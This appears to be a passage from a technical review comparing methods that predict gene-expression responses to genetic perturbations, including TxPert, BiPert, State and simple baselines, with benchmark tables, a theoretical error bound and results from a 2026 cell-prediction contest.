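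In their results, larger versions of AIDO.Cell, a network trained on gene activity, gave better descriptions, but even the largest ranked below the best knowledge-based descriptions. Three much more elaborate generative methods, given the best description, did not beat simply averaging neighbours. Further training improved one network when the researchers simulated silencing a gene, but made it worse when they used another procedure.

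Panagopoulos and colleagues provide a further comparison on six data sets, all with unseen single genes. The table shows some of their results, multiplied by 100. The correlation is between predicted and observed changes in the most affected genes.

| Method | Description of the perturbed gene | Squared error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Gene Ontology | 12.7 | 54.8 |
| Random forest | scFoundation | 11.8 | 51.9 |
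| Linear (ridge) regression | scFoundation | 12.3 | 46.0 |
| GEARS | Gene Ontology | 16.5 | 45.2 |
| Large Perturbation Model | Embedding table | 25.1 | 26.7 |
| Mean of training perturbations | None | 12.4 | 48.9 |
| No change | None | 14.6 | 33.2 |

GEARS and the best random forest both use the Gene Ontology, but the random forest does much better, so a good description is not enough if the model uses it badly. The dispute over scores matters here too, because this random forest has the highest correlation but a slightly larger squared error than predicting the mean. The Large Perturbation Model, a neural network, does worse than predicting no change. It has no outside information about genes, so an unseen gene presumably gets an untrained vector, which is the problem with embedding tables described earlier.

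TxPert relies on gene networks more directly. One part of the model summarises the unperturbed cell. The other starts with a vector for each gene and repeatedly mixes it with the vectors of the gene's neighbours in the network. A gene not perturbed in training can therefore get information from neighbours that were. The model combines the outputs of both parts to predict gene activity. It has only about eight million parameters.

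Wenkel and colleagues tested it on the same four cell lines. For unseen single genes, TxPert beat the mean, GEARS and scLAMBDA (a model that uses written gene summaries), while GEARS did worse than the mean. They also split the measured cells for each perturbation in half. On K562 and Jurkat cells, TxPert's predictions correlated with the observed changes about as well as the two halves correlated with each other. This standard is demanding, but a model could exceed it because each half contains more noise than the full data. TxPert was much further from the standard when scored on whether a prediction resembled the right perturbation more than the others. For unseen pairs, it beat the additive baseline, which the seven networks in the earlier study had failed to do.

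Randomly rewiring the connections in STRING, or progressively deleting them, reduced accuracy. This is the clearest evidence that the network itself matters. Rewiring only gives genes the wrong neighbours and doesn't change the size of the model.

But some of this knowledge may come from experiments on the "unseen" genes. Two of the four networks in the best version of TxPert are private maps that the company Recursion derived from its own perturbation screens. A gene missing from TxPert's training set may still have been perturbed in those screens. Using these maps is legitimate for a company that wants the best prediction, but it makes the test easier than predicting for a gene that nobody has perturbed.

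Huang and colleagues used descriptions that a protein language model computed from each protein's sequence, which require no experiment on the gene. They scored each method by the share of the 100 most strongly responding genes whose direction of change it predicted correctly. On RPE1 cells, a smooth regression model scored 2.3 percentage points higher than the mean. On K562 cells it showed no detectable gain, and the result on a third data set was inconclusive.

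The gain depended on how well the training genes covered the space of descriptions. It was 0.01 percentage points with a tenth of the RPE1 training set (about 87 genes), 1.7 with half, and 2.4 with all 871 genes. Huang and colleagues also prove a limit on prediction from descriptions, similar to the argument about the low and high worlds. Suppose the responses to two genes can differ by at most *L* times the distance between their descriptions, the nearest training gene is at distance *d*, and none of the training genes has an effect. Then no method can guarantee a squared error below (*Ld*)² for the new gene. More training perturbations can reduce *d*, but a larger network reduces neither *L* nor *d* unless it produces a better description.

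### Known genes in unseen cell types

If the gene was perturbed in the training data and only the cell type is new, a description of the gene matters less. Cole and colleagues compared a small network with State, a transformer that the Arc Institute built to predict across cell types. The small network did as well as State or better in three of six comparisons. When they replaced its gene descriptions with one-hot codes, most of its scores hardly changed. One-hot codes are enough here because the training data include each gene's effects in other cells, so every code has a trained coefficient.

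The effect itself has to carry over between cell lines. Wenkel and colleagues held out all perturbations from one of the four cell lines at a time but kept its control cells in the training data. TxPert beat their baseline in all four cases. Valence Labs, where several of them work, later said more cautiously that TxPert beats "most" alternatives in this test. *Learning Adaptive Perturbation-Conditioned Contexts for Robust Transcriptional Response Prediction* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.515 on held-out K562 cells for a linear model with descriptions from written gene summaries, compared with 0.460 for the best deep network.

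*How Far Can Linear Go?* (Sharma and Zelezniak, 2026) relaxes the assumption that perturbing a gene has the same effect in every cell line. Its linear model, BiPert, gives each perturbation a short code that is the same in every cell line, and gives each cell line its own matrix that converts codes into changes in gene activity. Estimating the matrix for a new cell line requires measuring some perturbations in that line. BiPert beat existing methods that use no outside biological knowledge.

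A second version needs as few as ten measured perturbations. It starts from the gene's average effect in the known cell lines and adjusts it within 30 common patterns of response:

prediction = average effect + shift + rescaling and mixing of the patterns

The shift has 30 parameters, and the rescaling and mixing together have 30 × 30 = 900. Ten perturbations provide only 10 × 30 = 300 numbers for estimating these 930 parameters, so the method penalises departures from the average effect. This penalty is again a form of partial pooling, here towards the assumption that effects are invariant.

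The official data for the Arc Institute's second contest included no such measurements. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) sets the task of predicting the effects of silencing genes in six cell lines, three of which were used for the final ranking. The teams received only control cells from each line and the names of the genes to silence, but they could train on any other data, including their own. Illumina (2026), a maker of DNA sequencing machines, won in November and credits its Billion Cell Atlas, a large collection of perturbation data. DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) gives the winning score as 0.4399 and reports that the top seven teams all used real experiments to find their answers. This fits the earlier finding that data from other perturbation experiments help more than pretraining on unperturbed cells. However, if a team had perturbed the test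 cell lines itself, those lines would no longer have been unseen categories for its model.
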